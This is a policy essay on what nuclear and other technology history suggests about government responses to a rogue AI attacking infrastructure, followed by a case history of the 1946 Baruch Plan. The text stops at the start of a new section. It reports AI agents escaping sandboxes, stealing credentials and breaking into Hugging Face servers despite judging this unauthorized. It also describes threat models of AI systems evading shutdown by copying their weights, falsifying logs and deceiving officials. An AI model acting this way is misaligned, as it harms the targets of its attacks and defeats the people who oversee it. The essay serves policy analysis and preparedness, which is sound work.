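# Nuclear weapons, electronics attacks and AI threats: what the history of dangerous technologies says about how governments would respond

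## The threat, the possible responses and how the cases are compared

Since 1945 governments have dealt with several technologies that could kill people on a very large scale. They have threatened one another with nuclear weapons and signed treaties to limit them, outlawed biological weapons, and on a few occasions bombed a rival's reactor before it could be used to make a bomb. People who debate the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often use this history to work out what a government would do if an AI system began to disrupt power, water or communications across a country. Nothing on that scale has happened, so these are the closest cases they have. Their usefulness depends on what the emergency would look like and how closely an AI system resembles a missile, a reactor or a germ.

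### What the emergency would look like

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society depends on, such as power, water, communications, finance and transport. Computers now run much of it. In a waterworks or a power plant, small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers run the pumps and monitor the process, and an intruder who gains access to them can stop or damage the machinery. In August 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies warned that unidentified attackers were probing Siemens controllers in the United States with AI-generated scripts, as Greig reported in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (2026).

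The harm so far has been modest. According to Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026), hackers altered the water pressure in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Switzerland has confirmed five cyberattacks by AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Three of the five targeted infrastructure operators, and two succeeded, as Constantin reported in *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026).

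People worry more about many failures at once. The closest precedent was an accident in 2024, when a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, cites it as a sign of how many organisations depend on the same few suppliers. An AI system attacking grids, water and finance together would exploit that dependence on purpose. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, presented people playing senior US security officials with a version of this scenario, a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

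A state might be behind such an attack. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that hackers had used its AI against about 30 companies and government agencies, and that they very likely came from a Chinese state-sponsored group (Veiga, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). Criminals could do the same for ransom, and often nobody can tell whether a state or criminals are responsible. In January 2026 an unknown attacker used commercial AI tools, mainly Claude, to break into a Mexican water utility. According to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, the AI identified a gateway to the industrial equipment as a valuable target without being told to look for one, then tried to guess the passwords and failed.

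An AI attack could also happen without anyone ordering it. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI was testing several models on hacking problems inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model can reach. Agents stuck on the problems found a way onto the internet, left one another messages in a shared software store, collected exposed credentials and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, to look for answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes dangerous actions "that no human directed". Some experts find this too dramatic. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents did what their training had rewarded and that the sandboxes' security was extremely lax. He may well be right about the cause, and lax security explains how the agents got out, but no person chose Hugging Face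 as a target.

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. The July agents fit that description for more than a week. Loss of control is more serious. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which is that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The July incident did not meet this definition, because OpenAI could still stop the test runs and did. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser one, which requires only that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system and that the consequences could be catastrophic. Chinese authorities are also worried about loss of control,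 and added preventing it as a principle in the 2025 update of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

### Why "switch it off" works for one server

A company can easily stop a model that runs on machines it controls. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, who says a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial" because someone can just unplug a cable. Vermeer says doing the same on a global scale is almost impossible.

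This is because a trained model is a set of numbers, its weights, stored in files. Anyone with the files and enough suitable chips can run many copies of the model. Vox has pointed out that companies already spread their models over multiple data centres to serve customers. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, described to Ortutay how an AI system might rent computing power from a cloud provider and run there. The system would look like a paying customer to the provider, and the original developer would be unable to switch it off.

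Divided ownership can make a rogue AI harder to stop, even within one country. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented space in another company's data centre. The developer has no control over the adapted version. The agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while the firm sees falsified logs and thinks all is well. None of the three companies can easily stop the agent alone. If there are also copies in other countries, more owners are involved, and they are subject to different laws.

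John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks the scenario of endless copies is "completely unrealistic" for now, because the best models need massive data centres and few places in the world could host them. This is the most important technical objection, but part of it will probably weaken over time. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could run a rogue system are smaller and more numerous than those that could have produced it. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. But breaking into a server is much easier than running a large model on it. Whether switching off a rogue system is a workable response depends on how many machines could host a copy and how quickly the copy could reach them.

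### The range of responses

Governments and companies could do any of the following, roughly in order of severity:

- Withdraw the model: the developer stops running it and locks away the weights, as OpenAI did with the research model that drove the July incident.
- Isolate a data centre: its operator or its network providers cut the connections to the outside.
- Cut the power to a data centre, at the building or from the grid.
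- Sabotage: agents of a state secretly damage the chips, software or power supply on which the system depends.
- Air strikes: a state bombs the data centre, possibly on another state's territory.
- Shut down networks: authorities disconnect a region, a country or, at the limit, the whole internet.
- Set off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), the burst of electromagnetic energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground, which can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area.

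*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses the last two, along with AI built to fight other AI.

Colgan and colleagues describe how each of the milder steps, the obvious ones to try first, could fail. Revoking an agent's passwords fails if it holds accounts nobody knows about. Withdrawing the model fails if copies already run on machines the developer does not control. Cutting off the network requires reaching many private companies, and may fail if even one connection is missed. Cutting the grid supply may have no effect for a while, since data centres have backup power, which kept them running when they lost grid power in two recent events. A capable system could also cause such failures, for instance by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown.

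The kind of failure also affects which response makes sense. Gruetzemacher separates adversarial loss of control, in which a system works to undermine human control, from accidental loss of control, in which, for example, many automated systems interact faster than people can follow. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that operators can quickly reset, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. Against an adversary, he recommends steps of rising severity, each kept in place until someone has confirmed that the threat is gone, because a surviving copy of the system could resume if they were lifted sooner. However, Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

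### Terms from the history of weapons

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that the actor wants to avoid. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after being struck first. This was known as mutual assured destruction (MAD), and neither attacked the other. Some strategists propose an AI counterpart, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI.

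Arms control is agreement between rivals to limit weapons they would otherwise build or use. The New START treaty of 2010, for example, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Verification is how the parties check that the others are keeping the agreement. Under New START, inspectors could visit a missile base, pick a missile and count the warheads on it.

A technology or material is dual-use if it has both peaceful and harmful applications. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and the German army used it as a poison gas at Ypres in 1915. An AI model that finds flaws in software is also dual-use, because the software's owner can repair the flaws and an attacker can exploit them.

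A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a new capability. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating.

Attribution means establishing who or what carried out an attack. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on 16 July 2026. OpenAI connected it to its own models on 20 July, after an alert about something else on its network. This case was easy because the company was examining its own systems and was willing to admit its models were involved. But the US agencies that warned about the Siemens controllers could not say who was responsible.

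### Five questions for comparing cases

We can compare any historical case with AI by asking five questions. Is there an opponent whom a government can threaten? Can it see and count the dangerous systems? Can it destroy them where they stand? How much would responding harm the government itself? Do states or private firms hold the technology? In the history of weapons, few cases have clearer answers than the missile silo, the concrete shaft from which a state launches a long-range nuclear missile.

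The silo belongs to a government with cities, armed forces and leaders it wants to keep, so a rival can threaten those. A victim can threaten a state that directs an AI attack in a similar way, if it can work out which state is responsible. Criminals fear arrest, if the police can find them. When nobody is in charge, it is unclear what a victim could threaten. Gruetzemacher suggests that good defences might deter a hostile AI system by making a takeover look uncertain. This assumes that the system weighs its chances and holds back when they are poor. The July agents are weak evidence on this because nobody threatened them, but they were not quick to give up. Of the tasks they discussed on their message board, 93% came from a set that no OpenAI model had solved. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and the intrusion continued.

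Silos are large, fixed and slow to build, and satellites can photograph them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of land-based launchers and relied on satellites to check, each promising not to interfere with the other's. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads on the missile inside, and submarines at sea were much harder to follow. Outsiders can photograph a big AI data centre, but the picture does not show which model is running inside, and copying a model's file leaves nothing to photograph. Developers also have trouble seeing what their own systems do. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its automated monitoring ten times. Half the attacks went undetected in all ten runs, and only eight were caught in all ten. Chips are physical objects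 and easier to count, which is why the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should run only with valid authorisation. The countries with access to such chips would have to agree to this.

Destroying a missile in its silo takes an accurate nuclear warhead, and the owner may launch the missile before the warhead lands, but a destroyed missile cannot be restored. A data centre is much easier to destroy, but copies of the AI system may survive elsewhere. Gruetzemacher describes an extreme case in which a rogue system splits its weights among household devices and leaves behind a small program that follows the news and restarts the system once restrictions ease. He concedes that the restarted system might run very slowly. If Thickstun is right that few sites can host a leading model, an AI system is more like a missile in a silo than it first appears,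 because shutting down a limited number of large sites could stop it.

A country that strikes a missile silo is harmed mostly by the other side's retaliation, which is why deterrence worked. A country that shut off networks and power to stop an AI would do much of the damage to itself, because its own hospitals and waterworks use them. Gruetzemacher expects a rapid shutdown of critical infrastructure to affect billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water. Unplugging one server does almost no harm to society by comparison, but it does hurt the company that owns it. Vermeer told Hall that this alone gives firms a reason not to use a working kill switch.

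Governments own nuclear missiles and can order them launched, moved or scrapped, but private companies own the leading AI models and most of the buildings that house them. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if a US company refused to stop a rogue system, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its power fast enough, and they would realistically have to go through the courts. Governments would also know less than the company did. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues found in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026) that governments in crisis exercises relied on what the developer chose to share, and that talks between countries moved too slowly for models that cross borders.

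## Arguments from analogy: what writers on AI have drawn from nuclear and biological history

Most people who write about AI and the history of weapons want to recommend a policy, such as a treaty, an inspectorate or a licensing rule. Their arguments usually take the form that the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong described in *Analogies at War* (1992): one event had features X and Y, a later event also has X, so the later event will probably have Y. For example, nuclear technology had peaceful and military uses and could kill on a huge scale, and states came to accept international inspection of it. AI has a similar mix of uses and dangers, so perhaps states will accept inspection of AI. This argument works only if states accepted nuclear inspection because of the danger, and it fails if they accepted it because uranium is scarce and easy to measure.

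### What researchers take from nuclear history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. She searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for articles and reports in English, then followed up their reference lists. She included only works that were mainly about AI risk or governance, drew explicitly on the nuclear case, examined some nuclear history or theory, and made recommendations. She sorted these into four problem areas: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

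Work on the early years mostly covers the period between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, when physicists knew that a bomb might be possible. Toby Ord looked at how Soviet spies got past the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the bomb. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until they are close to a very powerful system, because their ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind. Katja Grace studied the physicist Leo Szilard, who urged his colleagues to keep fission research secret, and judged his success limited or ambiguous. Other authors study the years just after the war, when governments seriously discussed handing nuclear technology to an international body, as in the failed Baruch Plan.

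Writers on international security have borrowed from Cold War strategy to develop ideas such as mutual assured AI malfunction. Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race by combining the logic of nuclear rivalry with that of patent races. In their model, safety spending can increase overall risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner. Most of these scholars avoid the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI has many uses besides weapons.

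Verification comes up repeatedly in the works on international institutions. Baker studied the successes and failures of nuclear verification, and thinks verification could become about as manageable for AI if inspectors concentrated on chips. Sastry and colleagues also want governments to control chips roughly as they control fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. They admit that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that releasing a trained model's weights has no nuclear equivalent.

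Hatz found the most optimism about regulation within a single country. Wasil and colleagues want to adopt a principle from nuclear power that would require developers to show that certain risks stay below a set threshold. Trout looks at nuclear liability law, which often makes a plant's operator responsible for an accident, caps what the operator has to pay and requires it to carry insurance.

The same differences between AI and nuclear technology come up throughout the 43 works. AI is software, it changes quickly, private companies lead its development, outsiders have trouble monitoring it, and governments do not agree about its dangers the way many authors believe they did after Hiroshima. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, because few of the authors want to copy a nuclear institution exactly. They take concepts such as deterrence, warnings about what failed, and precedents for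 bold ideas like an international monopoly on computing power. This seems right as a description of the literature, but it is a weak test of the comparison, since history can give someone a good idea without resembling AI very much. Hatz also chose works whose authors had already drawn lessons from nuclear history, so we would expect them to find the comparison helpful. Some of those authors are more careful. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the early nuclear age is a single case, and Ord notes that nobody can rerun history to see what else might have happened.

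### The case against the nuclear comparison

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, give three reasons for dropping the analogy. The first is that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, since businesses and governments can apply it to almost anything. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and the most important political use of fission is the bomb.

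Their second reason is that suppliers can't easily keep AI from anyone. They describe the system for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons as essentially an export cartel, which works because a bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium and few countries can supply them. For AI, the nearest equivalent is advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their production and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of restricted chips into China, Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

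The third reason is that even an old, crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. Horowitz and Kahn allow that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, might be an exception.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, point out that a country helping another to build a nuclear programme has to move reactors, fuel and scientists across borders, which intelligence agencies can see. But once a developer has released an AI model openly, almost nothing can stop it from spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards with some further training. Firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, compared with two built by governments. Klyman and Piliero also think nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military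 use, because a country can run power stations without making bomb-grade material. By contrast, an AI system that helps a chemist find new drugs could help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

These objections are strong against a plan to stop AI from spreading, but some of them matter less in an emergency, when a government would be facing a particular system that was already doing harm. The ease of copying AI would still matter a great deal, and so would its many uses, because a broad shutdown would disrupt them. But whether the strategic value of AI rises gradually or all at once would hardly matter when a city had no water.

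Critics of the analogy can also make nuclear history look simpler than it was. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of nuclear governance, objects to the idea of a hard line between peaceful and military uses. She points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line lay, and that states settled it through long political, legal and technical negotiation. She also thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the bomb from spreading. Several of the people involved doubted that they could stop it. If she is right, the lack of a clear line and of an agreed danger may not make AI as different from nuclear technology as the critics suppose.

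A more general reply is that all analogies are imperfect. USIP's *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry* quotes the historian David Hackett Fischer, who called a perfect analogy "a contradiction in terms". Hatz goes further and argues that finding a difference can be the useful part. Someone who asks why nuclear inspectors could not do the same job for AI learns that they would have no material to weigh, and may then consider having them count chips instead. This is a fair defence of using the analogy to design policy. It is less help for forecasting, because we can infer from a difference that governments may not do what they did before, but not what they would do instead.

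### An "IAEA for AI"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear energy and sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace proposal and began work in 1957. In May 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested the agency as a blueprint for regulating superintelligent AI, as Quartz reported. Altman repeated the idea at a summit in India in February 2026, saying that the world may need "something like an IAEA", able to respond rapidly as circumstances change, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

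In July 2026 Altman proposed a US-led international forum to oversee the AI companies. He again cited the IAEA, along with aviation safety rules and international financial standards. In SiliconANGLE's (2026) summary, he argued that rival powers have governed dangerous technologies together before, and that the IAEA policed civilian nuclear energy even while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals. That is true, but the agency did not stop the arms race between them.

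The heads of the other leading companies now prefer different models of regulation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind cited the IAEA as an example in 2025, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his current proposal to FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Companies would share new models with a standards body 30 days before release, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release. All three men agree that AI creates urgent dangers to national security. Critics of the nuclear analogy found less agreement a year or two earlier, but this agreement is among company heads, not states. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before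 taking action*, still want a global agency because they think AI is too important to leave to a few companies or powerful countries.

Hatz collects researchers' criticisms of the IAEA model, including that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules and that AI might develop faster than any such agency could respond. Many of the writers she reviewed would rather combine parts of several institutions. Horowitz and Kahn would build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. The IAEA's own history offers little support for Altman's wish for rapid response, since Röhrlich notes that states took more than a decade after the war to create it. She adds that Eisenhower also meant his proposal to make nuclear technology respectable and to secure American leadership, so a rival might reasonably ask whether a forum led by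 the United States had similar aims.

Klyman and Piliero suggest that governments limit what states do with AI, since they can't do much about who has it. The Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted how their ships behaved near one another, whatever ships each side had, and required them to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Klyman and Piliero propose that governments similarly notify each other of dangerous AI incidents and large training runs. Notification is one of the few proposals in this literature that would directly help during an emergency, when a government might need to persuade its rivals that it had not launched the attack. They also borrow from biology, proposing that companies assess the risks of an advanced system in a secure facility before releasing it, as scientists do for research on dangerous germs.

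### Vermeer's four technologies

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose these four partly because influential people were already recommending them as models for AI policy. He concluded that AI resembles each of them in some ways and that the best model depends on how AI develops.

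| Technology | Serious risk to safety or security | Hard to enter the field | Physical things to control | When the model would suit AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI is very dangerous, takes large resources and depends on hardware that governments can monitor |
| Internet | No | Less so over time | Yes | AI poses little risk |
| Encryption | Yes | No | No | Mainly a warning |
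| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes | AI is very dangerous but many people can build it |

The American government paid for much of the early internet and then deliberately left private groups to run it. These groups did not always do what it wanted. The body that sets the internet's technical standards once refused a US request to change them so that investigators could read communications more easily. Vermeer thinks people who want to govern AI in the same open way still have to explain how they would deal with its dangers, since the internet's designers foresaw few risks to human safety.

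Vermeer uses encryption as a cautionary example. In the 1970s the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop academics from spreading strong encryption methods. For the next two decades the US government classified encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. Determined users got hold of them anyway, and there is some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign ones. Engineers also built weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, which caused security problems for years. In 2023 researchers found a related flaw in a radio system used by public safety organisations. Vermeer therefore advises governments to be wary of any AI policy that depends heavily on restricting the distribution of software or model weights.

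The genetic engineering model relies on agreement among researchers. In the 1970s, scientists paused some experiments until they had agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference. They were a fairly small group discussing a narrow technical risk. When the Future of Life Institute published a letter in 2023 calling for a pause in large AI experiments, developers ignored it, including many who had signed it. Vermeer thinks things might go differently after an incident that made the public starkly aware of a catastrophic risk. He deliberately leaves biological weapons out of the comparison, so it offers little evidence about how states respond to biological attacks.

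Vermeer's conditions are more useful than a single analogy because we can check them as AI changes. One AI system could meet different conditions at different times. A model that only a rich company can train, on chips that governments can count, fits the nuclear row of the table. If someone steals or publishes its weights and many others can run it, it mostly fits the genetic engineering row instead. A government that planned only for the first situation would be badly prepared for the second.

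### What governments should do and what they would do

People use history to argue that governments should do something, perhaps because it worked before, or to predict that they will do it. These two claims are easy to confuse. The literature on AI and nuclear history is mostly about what governments should do. This is true of the 43 works Hatz chose partly because she excluded any that made no recommendations.

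In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) drafted an agreement under which states would stop dangerous AI research and verify that others had stopped too. They believe it would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but they say the political will to adopt it does not exist.

A few arguments in this literature do bear on what governments would do. Röhrlich found that the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons were those that states would accept, not the most foolproof ones available. Boudreaux, also covered in Hatz's review, argues that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in limiting the number of nuclear states. He does not expect a similar agreement on AI until the major powers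 share an idea of what a stable situation would look like. Both arguments suggest that the danger alone would not bring states to agree.

We should not trust forecasts of this kind too much, though. President Kennedy predicted that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to Vermeer, only ten have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. Kennedy had better information than almost anyone, and extrapolating within one technology is easier than extrapolating from one technology to another.

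### How leaders reason from history

In an emergency, a small number of officials would have to decide quickly, and they would probably use historical analogies themselves. In *Analogies at War*, Khong used interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to explain why the United States went to war in Vietnam in 1965. He argues that leaders use analogies to think through their decisions, as well as to sell policies they have already chosen. He counted the analogies that officials used both in public and in private, which is a sensible check because they had less reason to perform in private.

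Khong concluded that three analogies could account for American choices in Vietnam. They were Munich, where Britain gave in to Hitler's demands on Czechoslovakia in 1938, the Korean War, and Dien Bien Phu, the battle that France lost in Vietnam in 1954. In July 1965 President Johnson and his advisers were deciding whether to send 100,000 troops. George Ball argued against it, and Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, replied that staying out carried a greater risk of a third world war. He asked, "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" The comparison implied that withdrawing was appeasement and would lead to a bigger war later, without Lodge having to show separately that either was true of Vietnam.

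Khong (2021), in *Beware of Munich*, describes how a historical analogy gives a leader a view of what the problem is, how much is at stake, whether acting is morally right, what to do and how likely that is to work. The analogy can therefore rule out options before anyone has examined them. The Munich analogy is especially attractive because it rests on a belief that nobody can test, that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler.

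Analogies can also make leaders more cautious. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike on the Soviet missiles. According to Khong, this was partly because he feared repeating the mistakes of 1914 and did not want to carry out a Pearl Harbor in reverse. Two allies can read the same event differently. When Egypt took over the Suez Canal in 1956, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, saw its leader, Nasser, as another Hitler and joined France in using force. President Eisenhower did not accept the comparison and pressed Britain and France to withdraw. It would have been hard to predict both responses from the facts of the seizure alone.

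Leaders often choose these comparisons badly. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) summarise two earlier studies. Ernest May found that policymakers tend to take the first comparison that comes to mind without testing whether it fits. Robert Jervis found that they remember how an event turned out without looking carefully at what caused it, and seldom consider several analogies. Leaders are more likely to draw on events that are recent and vivid, or that they lived through, whether or not those events resemble the present in ways that matter.

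Researchers do something similar, but more deliberately. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give three reasons for relying on nuclear history. Two are the scale of the danger and the long record of agreements between enemies. The third is that people who work on AI already have shared intuitions about nuclear deterrence. These intuitions make the argument easier to follow, but they don't affect whether the comparison is accurate.

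Experiments suggest that voters would not reliably catch a bad historical analogy, so a leader who picked one might still find support for it. Blair and colleagues ran three experiments with 4,444 Americans, who read about a foreign policy problem and a president's response. When the president used a historical analogy, the share who thought he had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher on average than when he gave none. Other reasoned justifications worked about as well. The experiments measured public approval, not what presidents decide.

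All of this evidence comes from crises between states. Johnson's advisers had months to argue about Vietnam, but an AI emergency might leave officials only hours, which would probably make them rely even more on the first analogy that came to mind. An official who thought of Pearl Harbor would look for a country to retaliate against. One who thought of the faulty software update of 2024 would call the supplier and wait for a fix, and one who thought of an epidemic would want to isolate infected networks. A government might do any of these things in response to the same attack, at least until it knew the cause.

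## Case history: the attempt to control atomic weapons, 1944 to 1970

Writers on AI cite the atomic bomb more than any other case, and they mostly discuss the treaties and inspections of the 1960s and later. In 1946 the United States had formally proposed a much more ambitious plan, under which an international authority would control every dangerous part of the technology, but it failed within months. The limits that people now admire came two decades later, after the United States and the Soviet Union had built thousands of warheads and nearly gone to war over Cuba.

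Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, examined the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons that might apply to AI. They relied mostly on work about the United States, because historians have written much less about Soviet decisions.

### From Bohr's appeals to the Acheson–Lilienthal report

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who knew about the Manhattan Project, saw the danger of an arms race before anyone had tested a bomb. He met the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, in May 1944 and President Roosevelt in August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating over international control, though he said little about how such control would work. Roosevelt mainly came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk, although Bohr thought he had made an impression. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

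In September 1944 two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, that other countries could catch up within four years. They suggested sharing the basic science and sending international inspectors to check what others were doing. But few officials knew about the bomb project, and those who did were busy with the war. Serious planning began only after August 1945, when the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made the weapon public. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

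To prepare an American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, drafted much of the report, which the group finished in March 1946.

Oppenheimer and his colleagues did not think inspections would be enough. If countries could run their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to work out what each plant was really for. They proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority should own the world's uranium and thorium mines, the refineries and every plant that could help make a bomb. As Williams (2005) explains in *The Quick and the Dead*, any country found with its own enrichment plant would then clearly be breaking the rules. The authority would also do its own weapons research, so that its staff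 would know enough to spot new dangers. It would spread its plants among several countries so that no single country would be left holding all of them if the scheme collapsed.

Governments could still run power stations on fuel that the authority had "denatured", or made useless for bombs by mixing in another form of the same element. The technology was unproven, and the report acknowledged that a capable country might reverse the process. Other scientists soon criticised the idea as impractical, and they were right. Without denaturing, the separation between safe and dangerous activities was much less secure than the plan required.

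### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

In March 1946 President Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American plan at the UN. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for Acheson and Lilienthal. He added to the plan automatic punishment for violators, which could include an atomic attack, and insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment. He also wanted to leave mining and refining to private companies, and to begin with a survey of Soviet resources.

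Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying all existing ones, which were then all American.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous activities | An international authority, which also owns the mines | An international authority, but private firms mine and refine | National governments, with a UN committee checking compliance |
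| What happens early | The authority starts work and countries reveal their facilities in stages | A survey of Soviet resources | All countries ban the bomb |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At the end, with no date | Once controls are in place | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| What happens to violators | Mainly, other countries get a warning and can respond | Automatic punishment, with no veto | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws, and the veto stays |

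Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto, and may have made it so important to the American public that he could not compromise. But the veto hardly mattered. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, a UN veto would not stop the others from responding however they liked, including by going to war.

At the end of December 1946 the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. This was effectively a defeat, because the plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. According to *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, the UN formally dissolved the commission in 1952, long after it had stopped doing anything useful.

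### Why each side's order looked like a trap

Both governments said they wanted a world without national atomic weapons. They disagreed about who should give up what first.

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would begin by letting foreigners survey its uranium and learn about its atomic programme, while the United States would keep its bombs and could go on making more. If the Americans then decided that the controls were inadequate and withdrew, they would still have their bombs and would also know where to drop them. Wallace wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its technical progress and of its uranium supplies. The United States was asking to see both cards, after which "we will decide whether we want to continue to play the game". *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, asked why the Americans should be allowed to keep making bombs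 for most of the process.

Gromyko's plan had the opposite problem. The United States would have to destroy its bombs within three months, before anyone had built a reliable system for detecting secret ones. If the Soviet Union then continued its own programme in secret, the Americans might not find out until only the Soviet Union had a bomb. The United States had also sent most of its wartime army home, and American officials thought they needed the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of western Europe.

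An obvious compromise was to alternate small concessions. Bush had proposed something like this in November 1945. His plan started with shared science, moved to inspections and a gradual exchange of information, and ended with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses. The State Department's version let one stage begin before the previous one was complete. But the concessions were hard to match, because the Americans had the plants and knowledge to rebuild a bomb they had taken apart, while the Soviet Union could not make the location of a uranium mine secret again.

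Zaidi and Dafoe describe a related problem, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have analysed for arms control in general. Inspectors need enough access to be sure that nobody is cheating, but that access also shows a rival what to attack. In 1946, probably no inspection system could have satisfied the American military without seeming to Stalin like a threat to the survival of his state.

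### Whether either side meant its offer

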